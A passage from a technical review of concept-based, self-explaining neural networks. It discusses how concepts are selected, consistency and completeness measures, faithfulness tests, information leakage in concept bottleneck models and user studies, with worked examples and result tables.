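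An L1 penalty on the concept values favours neither kind. Suppose a digit network has one concept for a diagonal stroke and another for an ink blot, with these values on four images:

| Image | Label | Diagonal stroke | Ink blot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 norm | | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The stroke appears in every 7 and the blot is an accident of one scan, but both add 1.8 to the penalty. The formula doesn't include the labels, relevance scores or predictions, so changing them would make no difference. If anything, the penalty puts more pressure on the typical concept, the stroke, because lowering every active value by 0.1 reduces it by 0.3 for the stroke and only 0.1 for the blot.

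Any selection therefore has to come from the other terms in the loss. The classification loss favours concepts that help predict the label, but the reconstruction loss favours any that help the decoder reconstruct the input. The background often fills most of a photograph, so the network could keep a sky concept only because it helps reconstruction.

### Predicting from the concepts alone

Sinha and colleagues tie the concepts to the prediction with an extra part, the salient concept selection network T. It predicts the class from the concept values alone, and the model mixes its output with that of the main branch:

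ŷ = ω₁ A(h(x) ⊙ θ(x)) + ω₂ T(h(x)).

The symbol ⊙ means that each concept is multiplied by its relevance score, as in the 2018 design. The aggregator A is a two-layer network here, and T has three layers. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ are both 0.5 for digits, while for photographs and drawings of objects ω₁ is 0.8 and ω₂ is 0.2.

T receives no relevance scores, so it can predict well only if the concept values separate the classes. When it predicts badly, training adjusts the encoder. This works against a failure that Al-Shedivat and colleagues found in their own model, where the network that computes the weights does all the classifying. It also trains the concepts to be important for the prediction, which the L1 penalty can't do. T "selects" concepts only in the sense that it pushes the encoder to produce ones that predict the label. It does not switch any concept off, rank the concepts or shorten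 the explanation.

Sinha and colleagues keep an L1 penalty on the concept values, with a weight of 0.00001, but use it for a different purpose, to prevent degenerate solutions such as every concept being a unit vector. It is unlikely to do much to prevent them, because its weight is half the already tiny 0.00002 in the 2018 paper.

### Making images of one class share concepts

The other additions address typicality. Sinha and colleagues wanted concepts that carry over between domains, meaning different kinds of images of the same things, such as photographs and clip art of alarm clocks. Their networks train on many labelled images from one domain and a few from another, and are tested on images from the second. Three further losses make the concept values more similar where they should be.

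The first is a contrastive loss. The method makes altered copies of an image and compares their concept values with those of altered copies of other images:

L = −log( exp(s(e, e⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(e, e⁻)/τ) ).

Here s is a similarity measure, τ is a constant set to 0.5, e holds the concept values of the image, e⁺ those of one of its altered copies, and e⁻ those of the other images. If an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its copy and 0.1 to each of two other images, the loss is −0.91. If the similarity to the copy drops to 0.3, the loss rises to 0.29. The loss is therefore higher when concepts depend on details that the alterations destroy.

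The second loss uses a prototype for each class, a weighted average of the concept values of five images from the first domain and one from the second. It penalises the squared distance between an image's concept values and the prototype of its class. A third term rewards similar concept values for two images with the same label.

The prototype loss, which pulls concepts towards the prototypes, needs a moderate weight. On Office-Home, a set of images of 65 kinds of everyday objects, accuracy when adapting from art to clip art was 53.3% without the loss, 58.7% with a weight of 0.1 and 54.0% with a weight of 1. At the highest weight, the average distance to the prototypes had shrunk from 1.8 to 0.01, so the concepts contained almost no information about an image except its class.

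### What the consistency scores show

To measure the result, Sinha and colleagues use same-class consistency, the share of active concepts that two images of one class have in common:

| Images | 2018 design | With selection network | With all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| USPS digits | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| House numbers in street photographs | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
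| Vehicles, photographed or computer-drawn | 0.43–0.48 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.81 |
| Objects in eight domains (DomainNet and Office-Home) | 0.21–0.31 | 0.39–0.54 | 0.47–0.71 |

In the 2018 design, two pictures of the same kind of object shared less than a third of their active concepts. If the explanations for two alarm clocks use mostly different concepts, those concepts are not typical of alarm clocks. This weakness did not show in the design's high MNIST score, which is a good reason not to judge such models on digits.

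The selection network raised consistency on every dataset. It may not account for the whole increase, because the paper's discussion of these scores describes the framework as already containing the same-class term. The further gain from training with all the losses is less informative, since one of them trains almost exactly what the score measures. BotCL, a rival model that also trains for similarity within a class but has no selection network, scored 0.49 to 0.73 on the same eight domains.

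The selection network alone barely changed accuracy. In 25 of 27 pairings of training and test domains, accuracy matched that of the 2018 design to every printed digit. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to weak regularisation in both models. But two separately trained networks rarely agree that exactly, so some caution about these figures is warranted. With all the losses, accuracy on Office-Home rose from 52.5% to 58.7% when the model was trained on art and tested on clip art, and accuracy on USPS after training mainly on MNIST rose from 43% to 60%.

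### Two objections to the design

The second branch, T, bypasses the relevance scores. Suppose the main branch scores an image 1.0 for "7" and 1.2 for "2", while T scores it 2.0 and 0.5. With equal weights, the totals are 1.5 and 0.85, so the model predicts "7". But the concepts and relevance scores shown to the user come from the main branch, which scored "2" higher. The user also can't work out what each concept contributed to T's scores, because T's three layers can combine the concepts in complicated ways. The aggregator is no longer a plain sum either. The change may well improve the concepts, but it removes the property that made the 2018 design self-explaining.

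The other objection concerns class detectors. Sinha and colleagues used as many concepts as classes because they wanted at least one concept for each class. Class detectors would get a perfect consistency score, suit T and minimise the distance to the prototypes. An encoder with every concept active on every image would also get a perfect consistency score. Comparing the overlap within a class with the overlap between classes would expose that encoder but not the class detectors.

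The prototype images suggest that some concepts are broader than a single class. Among concepts picked at random, one responded to wings, both on aeroplanes and on some oddly shaped cars. Another responded to round faces on alarm clocks and rotary telephones, and a third to flat screens on televisions and monitors. Explanations need features of this kind. It remains unclear how many of the concepts are like this, and consistency is not enough to determine the number.

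### Completeness

Consistency concerns one class at a time and says nothing about whether the concepts together are enough to explain the predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure for this. They take a trained network, keep only the concept values at one of its layers, and train a small extra network to turn these back into something the remaining layers can use. The completeness score is

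(accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of guessing).

On film reviews labelled positive or negative, guessing is right half the time, and the full model was right 90% of the time. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8%.

Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts, and Yeh and colleagues show why with an example. Suppose a model answers "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present and "no" otherwise, and each concept is present half the time. Knowing only one of them is no better than guessing, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0, and a method that tested concepts one by one would discard both, even though the pair has a completeness of 1.

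The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the credit among concepts. It adds the concepts in every possible order and averages how much completeness rises when each one is added. Suppose two concepts raise completeness from 0 to 1 together, but neither raises it alone. Whichever comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each gets 0.5. Two exact duplicates that are each sufficient alone would also get 0.5 each, because the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Removing one concept lowers completeness to 0 in the first case but leaves it unchanged in the second. Since the scores are the same in both cases, they are a poor guide to which concepts can be removed, even though they share credit fairly.

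Yeh and colleagues also trained concepts to be complete. The training objective rewarded concepts whose nearest image patches or phrases resembled one another, and penalised similarity between concepts. On a synthetic dataset with 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels, people looking at the examples for each concept identified all five. With four other methods, they identified an average of 2.75 to 3.9. On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the method learned 70 concepts, and removing near-duplicates left 53. Several classes shared some of these concepts, such as a grass texture that counted towards squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

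The grass concept is typical and important to the model, but grass is not a feature of a rabbit. Two of the film-review concepts mostly contain negative phrases and the other two mostly positive ones, so they nearly restate the label. A high completeness score can't rule out either problem.

### Learning a large pool first

More recent methods separate learning the concepts from choosing them. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of candidates from the internal activity of a trained network, and a later step selects which to use. The sparsity penalty then only has to separate features that the network has mixed together. Q-SENN similarly selects 50 features from 2,048, but its candidates are the network's own features.

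Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, applied this to CLIP. They trained the autoencoder on a large set of captioned images with a reconstruction loss and an L1 penalty on the units. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so they named each unit after the closest of 20,000 common English words. For each new task, they kept the pool fixed and trained a linear classifier on it, with an L1 penalty on the class weights.

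This kind of selection does use the labels. A unit that helps no class gets weights near zero, while one that helps several can keep a large weight for each. With the larger of two CLIP models, a classifier using these units reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 80.2% for a linear classifier on CLIP's ordinary features. Both reached 55.1% on a set of photographs of places. In a user study, the units were easier to recognise than CLIP's own neurons, particularly the units that closely matched their names. Rao and colleagues nonetheless state that sparsity doesn't guarantee that a unit matches a human concept.

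Names can mislead too. When they removed the word "bridge" from the vocabulary, two units for different kinds of bridges became "Prague" and "Lisbon".

An experiment by Rao and colleagues shows why people may want to overrule the automatic choice. In the training photographs, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test photographs mixed the two. The researchers trained a classifier with five concepts per class, then kept only the concepts about birds. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4% overall, and from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds on water. The background concepts had been typical of their classes and important to the predictions, but using them made the classifier less accurate on the test photographs.

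### Choosing concepts that rebuild the image

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) presents PCBM-ReD, which chooses concepts in two stages. First, a multimodal language model describes the 20 images that most strongly activate each unit of a sparse autoencoder, and a language model turns the descriptions into candidate concepts. The language model then rates each candidate's relevance to the task from 1 to 10, with instructions to give lower scores to backgrounds and anything that isn't visible. PCBM-ReD keeps the candidates rated above 6.

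The second stage uses no labels. It adds concepts one at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the error in reconstructing CLIP's embeddings of the training images from its embeddings of the concepts' text. It skips any concept that the ones already chosen can reproduce exactly. This rule favours typical concepts, since a concept that occurs in many images reduces the total error more. A concept's importance is measured only by the language model's ratings and, at the end, by a linear classifier.

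Average accuracy over 11 datasets was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features. In tests on three of the datasets, accuracy levelled off at about 300 concepts.

The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large enough set of independent concepts can rebuild nearly any image representation, whatever the concepts mean. The CLIP model that Gong and colleagues use represents an image as 768 numbers, and they search for the best number of concepts to explain it between 650 and the whole pool. The accuracy without any training examples fits this reading, at 69.73% with the concepts and 69.69% for CLIP itself. Users see only the top three concepts for each prediction, and these can be odd. The top concept for a photograph of a Tibetan terrier was a dark brown creature with black and white stripes.

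### Counting the concepts behind a prediction

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares models at equal numbers of contributing concepts. For one class and image, the number is the fewest concepts that together supply at least 95% of the total contribution, ignoring signs. In the digit example, with contributions of 1.8, 0 and 0.2, the first concept supplies 90%, so the number is two. The paper averages this number over all images and classes.

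They also re-ran *Discover-then-Name* under this limit. With five contributing concepts on average, its ImageNet accuracy fell from the original paper's 79.5% to 60.2% with the larger CLIP model, and from 72.9% to 46.7% with the smaller one. The drop shows how much of the original accuracy came from adding up many small contributions, which a list of top concepts leaves out.

Their own method takes its pool from a classifier already trained for the task. It discards units that are active on few training images, and raises the cut-off as long as the classifier still works almost as well on the rebuilt features. The measure is

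1 − (L(rebuilt) − L(original)) / (L(zero) − L(original)),

where L is the classification loss with the features rebuilt by the autoencoder, with the original ones, or with all of them set to zero. If these losses are 1.2, 1.0 and 5.0, the measure is 0.95. Pruning may lower it by about 0.01. The rule covers both senses of "representative", since it removes the least typical units and checks that the predictions did not need them.

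GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, then names each remaining unit, and the method merges units with nearly identical names. Because the researchers treat a name as a guess about what a unit does, they have GPT-4.1 mark whether each concept is present in up to about 1,000 images, and train a new concept layer on these marks.

| Dataset | Units in the pool | Concepts kept | Accuracy of the original classifier | Accuracy with five contributing concepts |
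|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | 512 | 278 | 76.7% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions, 7 types | 512 | 73 | 79.4% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 8,192 | 2,648 | 76.2% | 72.2% |

The method beat all the others in the comparison, at a cost of three to seven points against the original classifiers.

De Santis and colleagues then tested whether the meaning of the concepts mattered. On the bird dataset, they replaced every concept name with nonsense such as "bird pizza", had the language model label the images for these new concepts, and retrained the model. When three to five concepts contributed to each prediction, the real names gave clearly better accuracy. With about ten or more, the nonsense names did about as well, because a classifier with enough concepts can reconstruct the original features from almost any set of them, which is a form of leakage. High accuracy is therefore evidence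 of well-chosen concepts only when each prediction uses very few.

### Adding the concept that explains current failures

*AnyBottle* builds the list from nothing. It starts with a frozen image model, a pool of 8,192 units from a sparse autoencoder, and an ordinary two-layer network, the teacher, trained on the same image model. The aim is a short list of concepts from which a simple classifier, the student, can match the teacher. Each round has four steps:

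1. Fit the teacher's outputs as well as possible with the concepts chosen so far, and record what is left over for each image, the residual R.
2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the regions that matter to the teacher but not to the student.
3. List the units that are active in those regions, preferring units that are strongly active and that recur across several of the images.
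4. Add the unit with the highest score, then retrain the student.

The score of a unit with values c across the images is

‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖.

Suppose the student's output for one class is 2 too low on the first two of four images and correct on the others, so R = (2, 2, 0, 0). A unit with values (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 4/1.41 = 2.83. A unit active on all four images, (1, 1, 1, 1), scores 4/2 = 2. A unit with values (0, 0, 5, 5) scores 0 despite its large values. Multiplying a unit's values by 10 doesn't change its score, so the score is unaffected by the rescaling that can make an L1 penalty ineffective.

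The rule also avoids most duplicates. Once the list contains a concept, the residual no longer includes what that concept can explain, so a copy would score about zero. The rule could still miss the concept pair in the example from Yeh and colleagues, because neither concept reduces the error until the other is on the list.

On Imagenette, an easy set of ten ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped with golf balls. Selection stops when the student comes close enough to the teacher or no longer improves.

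The final training step repeatedly cuts off the list of concepts at a random point, so the student learns to predict from only the first few. At test time, it can stop adding concepts once its confidence is high enough. Its confidence exceeded 90% for a gorilla after two concepts and reached 95% for a polar bear after 14.

The paper also reports what happened when the method picked units at random:

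| Dataset | Concepts selected | Accuracy minus teacher's | Concepts picked at random | Accuracy minus teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 10 classes | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dog breeds, 10 classes | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines, 15 classes | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Animals and machines, 20 classes | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers, 102 classes | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
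| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On five of the six datasets, random units came within 1.5 points of the teacher's accuracy. Careful selection on those datasets shortened the list of concepts, by a factor of more than five on Imagenette, but hardly changed the accuracy. The choice of concepts decided whether the model worked only on the skin lesion dataset. These results agree with the nonsense-word test, and they mean that the main reason to select concepts carefully is to have fewer of them to check.

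The selected concepts were also more coherent, as measured by the similarity of the image regions that activate each concept most strongly. The average score over the six datasets was 0.362 with the full method and 0.272 with random units. But a class detector could also score well, and on four of the datasets the method began with one class-specific concept for every class. On the flowers dataset, these could make up as many as 102 of the 166 concepts.

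The method also works on text. On news articles in four categories, the student reached 90.4% accuracy with 94 concepts, the same as a linear classifier using 31,477. However, a weak teacher limits the student's accuracy. When the teacher was a small language model that classified sentences from medical abstracts only slightly better than chance, the student reached 43.8% with 23 concepts, while a linear classifier using the whole pool of concepts reached 70.9%.

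For the same reason, if the teacher relies on a misleading background, *AnyBottle* will select a concept for that background. According to the paper, a short list should make such concepts easier to notice. People would have to look at the images as well as the names, since the automatic naming labelled one Imagenette concept "fuel nozzle" although several of the images that the concept responded to showed chainsaws.

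Selection is limited to the concepts in the pool. With an autoencoder trained only on general images, the skin-lesion model fell 12.4 points short of its teacher. Training the autoencoder further on the task cut the gap to 2.2 points, a slightly larger improvement than that from replacing random selection with the full method. The pool can also change between training runs of the autoencoder.

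## Whether the explanations are faithful

Researchers use "faithful" for three different properties, and a network can have one without the others. Suppose an explanation lists a diagonal stroke with a relevance score of 2.0 and a contribution of 1.8 to the score for "7". The first property is that the concept really added 1.8 and that all the contributions add up to the class score. The second is that the score would rise at a rate of 2.0 if the concept grew slightly stronger. The third is that the concept responds to diagonal strokes.

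The claim about the sum holds by construction, because the network computes the class score by adding the contributions. In the running example, setting the first concept's relevance score to zero lowers the score for "7" from 2.0 to 0.2, a drop equal to the concept's contribution of 1.8. The drop would also match the contribution in an untrained network. The claim fails only if the prediction also depends on something outside the sum, such as the second branch in the model of Sinha and colleagues.

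Sparsity makes the sum short enough to show in full but can't make it more exact, because 300 contributions add up as reliably as three.

### The deletion test

The true importance of a concept is rarely known, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a common substitute to test faithfulness. They removed a concept, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and checked whether concepts with higher relevance scores caused larger falls. They argue that this test is more reliable for a self-explaining network because removing a concept only requires setting its relevance score to zero. Removing a feature from an ordinary image network means something like painting pixels black.

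They ran the test on several tabular datasets, comparing their network with LIME and with SHAP, a post-hoc method based on Shapley values. On these datasets the network used raw features, and they tested learned concepts separately on MNIST. They report that their model did better but show the correlations only in plots.

A model that adds up contributions is almost guaranteed a good result. In the running example, deleting each of the three concepts lowers the class score by 1.8, 0 and 0.2 respectively. Their relevance scores are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.91 with the drops. The correlation is below 1 only because each drop equals the concept's contribution, which depends on the concept's value as well as its relevance score. In the actual test, the scores of the other classes also affect the probabilities, which can lower the correlation further.

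The test can't detect wrong slopes. In the earlier example with the true rule y = x₁ + 3x₂, a network with weights (7, 0) predicts 14 at the point (2, 4). Setting the first weight to zero lowers the prediction by 14, and setting the second to zero doesn't change it. The drops match the weights perfectly, even though the true slopes are 1 and 3.

Deletion also leaves the image unchanged, so the relevance network still processes the diagonal stroke when it computes the other relevance scores. Erasing the stroke from the image could instead change every number in the explanation.

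### Correct slopes and overlapping concepts

The gradient penalty checks the slopes more directly, because it measures the gap between the actual slopes and those that the relevance scores predict. But when concepts overlap, different relevance scores can all give a penalty of zero. If two concepts always have the same value, and the class score is twice that value, relevance scores of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all predict the right slope for every pixel. The last pair would suggest to a user that the second concept counts against the class.

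An L1 penalty on the relevance scores would discourage (5, −3), which has a norm of 8, but it would penalize the other two equally, because both have a norm of 2.

### How a concept can mean something else

The sum and the slopes can both be right while the meaning is wrong. Suppose one concept has a value of 0.95 for 7s with a diagonal stroke, so its prototype images all show such strokes. For digits without a stroke, its value is 0.1 for a 3, 0.2 for a 5 and 0.3 for an 8. A second concept always equals 1. Let the relevance scores of the two concepts be fixed at (0, 0) for "3", (10, −1.5) for "5", (20, −4) for "8" and (40, −12) for "7". The class scores are then:

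| Image | "Stroke" concept | Score for "3" | Score for "5" | Score for "8" | Score for "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −4 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 with a diagonal stroke | 0.95 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 26 |

The network classifies every image correctly. The contributions add up, and the slopes are exact because the relevance scores never change. Yet the explanation for the image of an 8 assigns 6 points to a diagonal stroke that isn't there. The concept's exact value encodes the class, which is leakage. Prototype images can't reveal this leakage, because they show only the inputs with the highest values for the concept.

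Setting every value up to 0.3 to zero would erase this code, so sparsity with exact zeros can remove some leakage. But differences between high values, such as 0.91 and 0.95, could still encode the class. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) also point out in *GlanceNets* that sparsity alone can't stop a network from learning features that mean nothing to people.

### Experiments on leakage

Most studies of leakage use labelled concepts, because a label fixes what a concept should mean and so lets researchers measure what else it carries. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to output the probability that a digit is a 4 and the probability that it is a 5. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept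 labels could not help, and guessing would have been right half the time. The second network was right 69% of the time.

This happens because the probability of "4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance carries a good deal of information about the image in general. Leakage occurred even though Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concepts before the odd-or-even task, so keeping the task out of concept training doesn't prevent it.

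They also tried concepts with no meaning at all. Each one recorded which side of a randomly placed plane an image fell on, in the space of all possible images. The task was again to tell odd from even, this time with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

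The gap between the last two columns is a simple measure of leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used it on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the label. Accuracy was high with exact concept values and fell to about 50% when they were rounded to yes or no. But the measure misses some leakage, since 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts were enough for 78% accuracy on the digits.

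Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data whose label depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, and gave a network concept labels for only two of them. When they trained it on the concepts and the label together, it reached an AUROC of 0.999, while a network given the two true facts reached only 0.875. Both learned concepts also encoded information about the missing fact. Adding a third, unlabelled concept didn't solve this, because it didn't reliably represent the missing fact. Self-explaining networks may have the same problem, since all their concepts are unlabelled.

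Leakage let this network predict well from an incomplete list of concepts. Researchers disagree about whether to eliminate leakage, and the position paper *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends it.

Removing the correlation between concepts doesn't fix leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that does this and could still predict each of three concepts from parts of the network meant for the others. So the low correlation between the concepts of *C-SENN* isn't evidence against leakage.

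*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) is the study closest to the case of a self-explaining network. Its models graded knee X-rays from a single labelled concept. When the researchers trained the concept and the grade together, the typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50, whichever of ten concepts they used. A model given the true value of the same concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, so the learned concept must have carried information about the grade beyond its stated meaning. When they trained the two stages separately, the errors rose to between 0.58 and 0.79, and most of the advantage disappeared. A self-explaining network also trains its encoder on the task labels, and it has no concept labels to fix what each concept means.

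Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected each concept in bird photographs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise found that such maps generally missed the expected regions and were often similar for different concepts.

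This evidence is weaker than the error figures. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing mapping methods may not suit these models. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points to the data, because the bird dataset gives every image of a species the same concept labels, even when a feature isn't visible. A network trained on these labels has to predict leg colour even when the bird's legs are hidden.

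Marconato and colleagues treat leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. A model trained only on 4s and 5s can't handle other digits properly, so their model, GlanceNet, detects and rejects them. In their illustration, it rejects a 3 because the digit's concept values are far from those typical of 4s and 5s, and an 8 because the decoder reconstructs it badly. This wouldn't help with the knee X-rays, where the concepts leaked on ordinary images.

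GlanceNets also need labels for some of the concepts. Marconato and colleagues argue that without any labels, no method can guarantee that each concept follows a single underlying factor, and they name the 2018 design as an example. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) objects that even with labels, GlanceNets are meant to recover the factors that generated the data, which may not be the concepts a user thinks in.

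### Replacing the concepts with random ones

*Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean. The data are networks of texts, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The model measures how well each paper and its neighbours match a list of phrases, such as "Hidden Markov Models", and predicts the paper's topic from those matches. To choose the list, the researchers give every candidate phrase an adjustable gate, put an L1 penalty on the gates, and keep the phrases with the highest gate values, 30 by default.

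For the test, the researchers replaced the phrases with arbitrary numbers such as "1" and "99". With short lists, these random concepts did much worse than the real ones, but they improved relative to the real ones as the lists grew, until they did nearly as well. When the researchers changed the mix of classes between the training and test data, the random concepts failed at every length.

This is the strongest argument for small concept sets. Like the nonsense-name test by De Santis and colleagues, it suggests that accuracy depends on what the concepts mean only when there are few of them. It also shows that shifted test data can expose meaningless concepts that ordinary test data would not.

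But the case is hard to extend to self-explaining networks. Han and colleagues froze the part that matches texts with phrases before training on the labels, to avoid leakage. The knee X-ray models had the shortest possible list, a single concept, and still leaked when that concept was trained partly on the label. A short list limits how many numbers carry information about an image, but not how much information each one carries. Learned concepts also have no names to replace with random ones, so the test would have to change. A list of 30 phrases is also still a lot for a person to read.

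### Tracing a concept back to the pixels

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact sum from the concepts back to the image. In its classifier, pixel contributions add up to each concept's value, and concept contributions add up to each class score. A sparse autoencoder with a top-k rule finds the concepts inside the network without concept labels, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction.

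The network consists of B-cos layers. A unit in such a layer multiplies its input x by a list of weights w of length 1, then scales the result by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1).

If B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (4, 3), then w · x is 4.8, the cosine is 0.96, and the output is their product, 4.608. This equals 0.576 × 4 + 0.768 × 3, so each input contributes 2.304. Because there are no constant terms, every layer is equivalent to multiplying its input by a matrix of weights. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives a single set of weights from pixels to concepts, or from concepts to classes.

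These weights depend on the input, as relevance scores do, and they aren't slopes. In the example, the weights are 0.576 and 0.768, but the true slopes are about 0.41 and 0.98. FaCT therefore makes the sum exact down to the pixels but doesn't make the slopes correct.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their contributions, and class scores and accuracy fell faster than when the order came from earlier methods' importance measures. This deletion test is more informative than the 2018 test because the later layers recompute the prediction without the deleted concept. Adding the concepts lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%.

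The pixel maps help people interpret a concept by showing exactly where in the image its value comes from, but they still have to work out what the highlighted regions have in common.

### Preserving predictions as well as activity

Reconstruction is one of the main constraints on learned concepts, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) shows this for methods that explain a finished classifier by approximating its internal activity with a few concepts. A small reconstruction error can have a large effect if the classifier gives it a large weight. With a weight of 20, an error of 0.1 shifts a class score by 2. In one of the paper's tests, a standard network classified photographs of trains perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 40% when its internal activity was replaced with the reconstruction from CRAFT, an earlier method.

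FACE adds a penalty on the difference between the predictions from the original activity and from the reconstruction. With it, the network classified all the test images correctly. Bhusal and colleagues measure faithfulness by deletion and insertion, that is, by how quickly accuracy falls when they remove the most important concepts first, and how quickly it recovers when they add them to a blank representation. They also measure how far a few concepts dominate the explanation. The table shows the results for ImageNet, where higher is better except in the last row:

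| Measure | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| Insertion | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| Dominance of a few concepts | 0.835 | 0.895 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.451 | 0.497 |

FACE's explanations were more faithful, though its reconstruction was slightly worse. The 2018 design doesn't rely on reconstruction alone either, because the classification loss trains the same concepts.

A more faithful concept may also be less intuitive. For photographs of people with grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair and FACE highlighted facial features. If FACE is right, most people would prefer the wrong explanation. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people understand FACE's concepts.

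### Guarantees for concept names

To name a concept automatically, researchers usually compare it with a list of candidate names on a set of test images and choose the best match. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far an unlucky choice of images can mislead this procedure. Suppose the measure of a match is accuracy, the share of images on which the concept and the name agree. With probability 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every candidate is then within

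√( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value, where m is the number of candidates and n the number of images. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.023. The chosen name can be at most twice that, 0.046, worse than the best name on the list.

The guarantee depends heavily on the measure. If a feature appears in one of every 1,000 images, the margin for AUROC grows to 0.73, which is too large to be useful. Accuracy has a small margin but is lenient, because if a unit is active on 5% of images, a name that never applies agrees with it 95% of the time.

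Yan and colleagues also repeat the naming on 100 random resamples of the images and keep the most frequent names until these account for at least 95 of the runs. They prove a lower limit on the chance that this set contains the right name, provided that the right name is among the candidates and matches clearly better than any other. A learned concept may correspond to none of the candidates, in which case neither condition is met.

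Leakage can occur even when a concept matches its name well. If researchers count the stroke concept in the earlier example as present when its value is above 0.5, it matches the name "diagonal stroke" perfectly, but its values below 0.5 still encode the class.

### What people do with concept explanations

The largest user study of concept explanations tested them as an aid to decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had 363 people sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, and 342 people tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. Its six concepts all came from labels in the datasets, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. The average accuracy of the participants was:

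| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the model | 76% | 73% |
| The model's prediction | 81% | 79% |
| The prediction and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with the option to change concepts | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the last three rows are too small to be statistically reliable, so most of the benefit could come from the prediction itself. But seeing the concepts helped people notice some of the model's mistakes. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction.

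People mostly used the option to change concepts where it was needed. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the correct ones. But about a third of those who had the option never used it. Among the rest, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, reliably higher than with the prediction alone. However, excluding people after the fact undoes the random assignment, and those who used the option may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation is unlikely to fully explain the higher accuracy, because the same exclusion made no difference with the emails.

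The conditions favoured concept explanations. The researchers trained the concepts separately from the final classifier, which limits leakage, and chose sparrow photographs in which every concept was clearly visible. Two earlier studies of how well people perform with concept explanations had only 13 to 15 people per condition.

There is less evidence about concepts learned without labels. The students who rebuilt the 2018 model rarely found an explanation that made sense. In a study of FaCT, 38 volunteers rated its concepts as far more interpretable than the ordinary units of the same kind of network. Adding the pixel maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. But the published comparison covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps, and low scores tend to rise on a second rating anyway. The volunteers judged whether they could find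 a meaning in each concept, but they didn't use the concepts to make decisions. A concept that leaks can also look just as meaningful as one that doesn't.

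## Whether small changes to the input change the explanation

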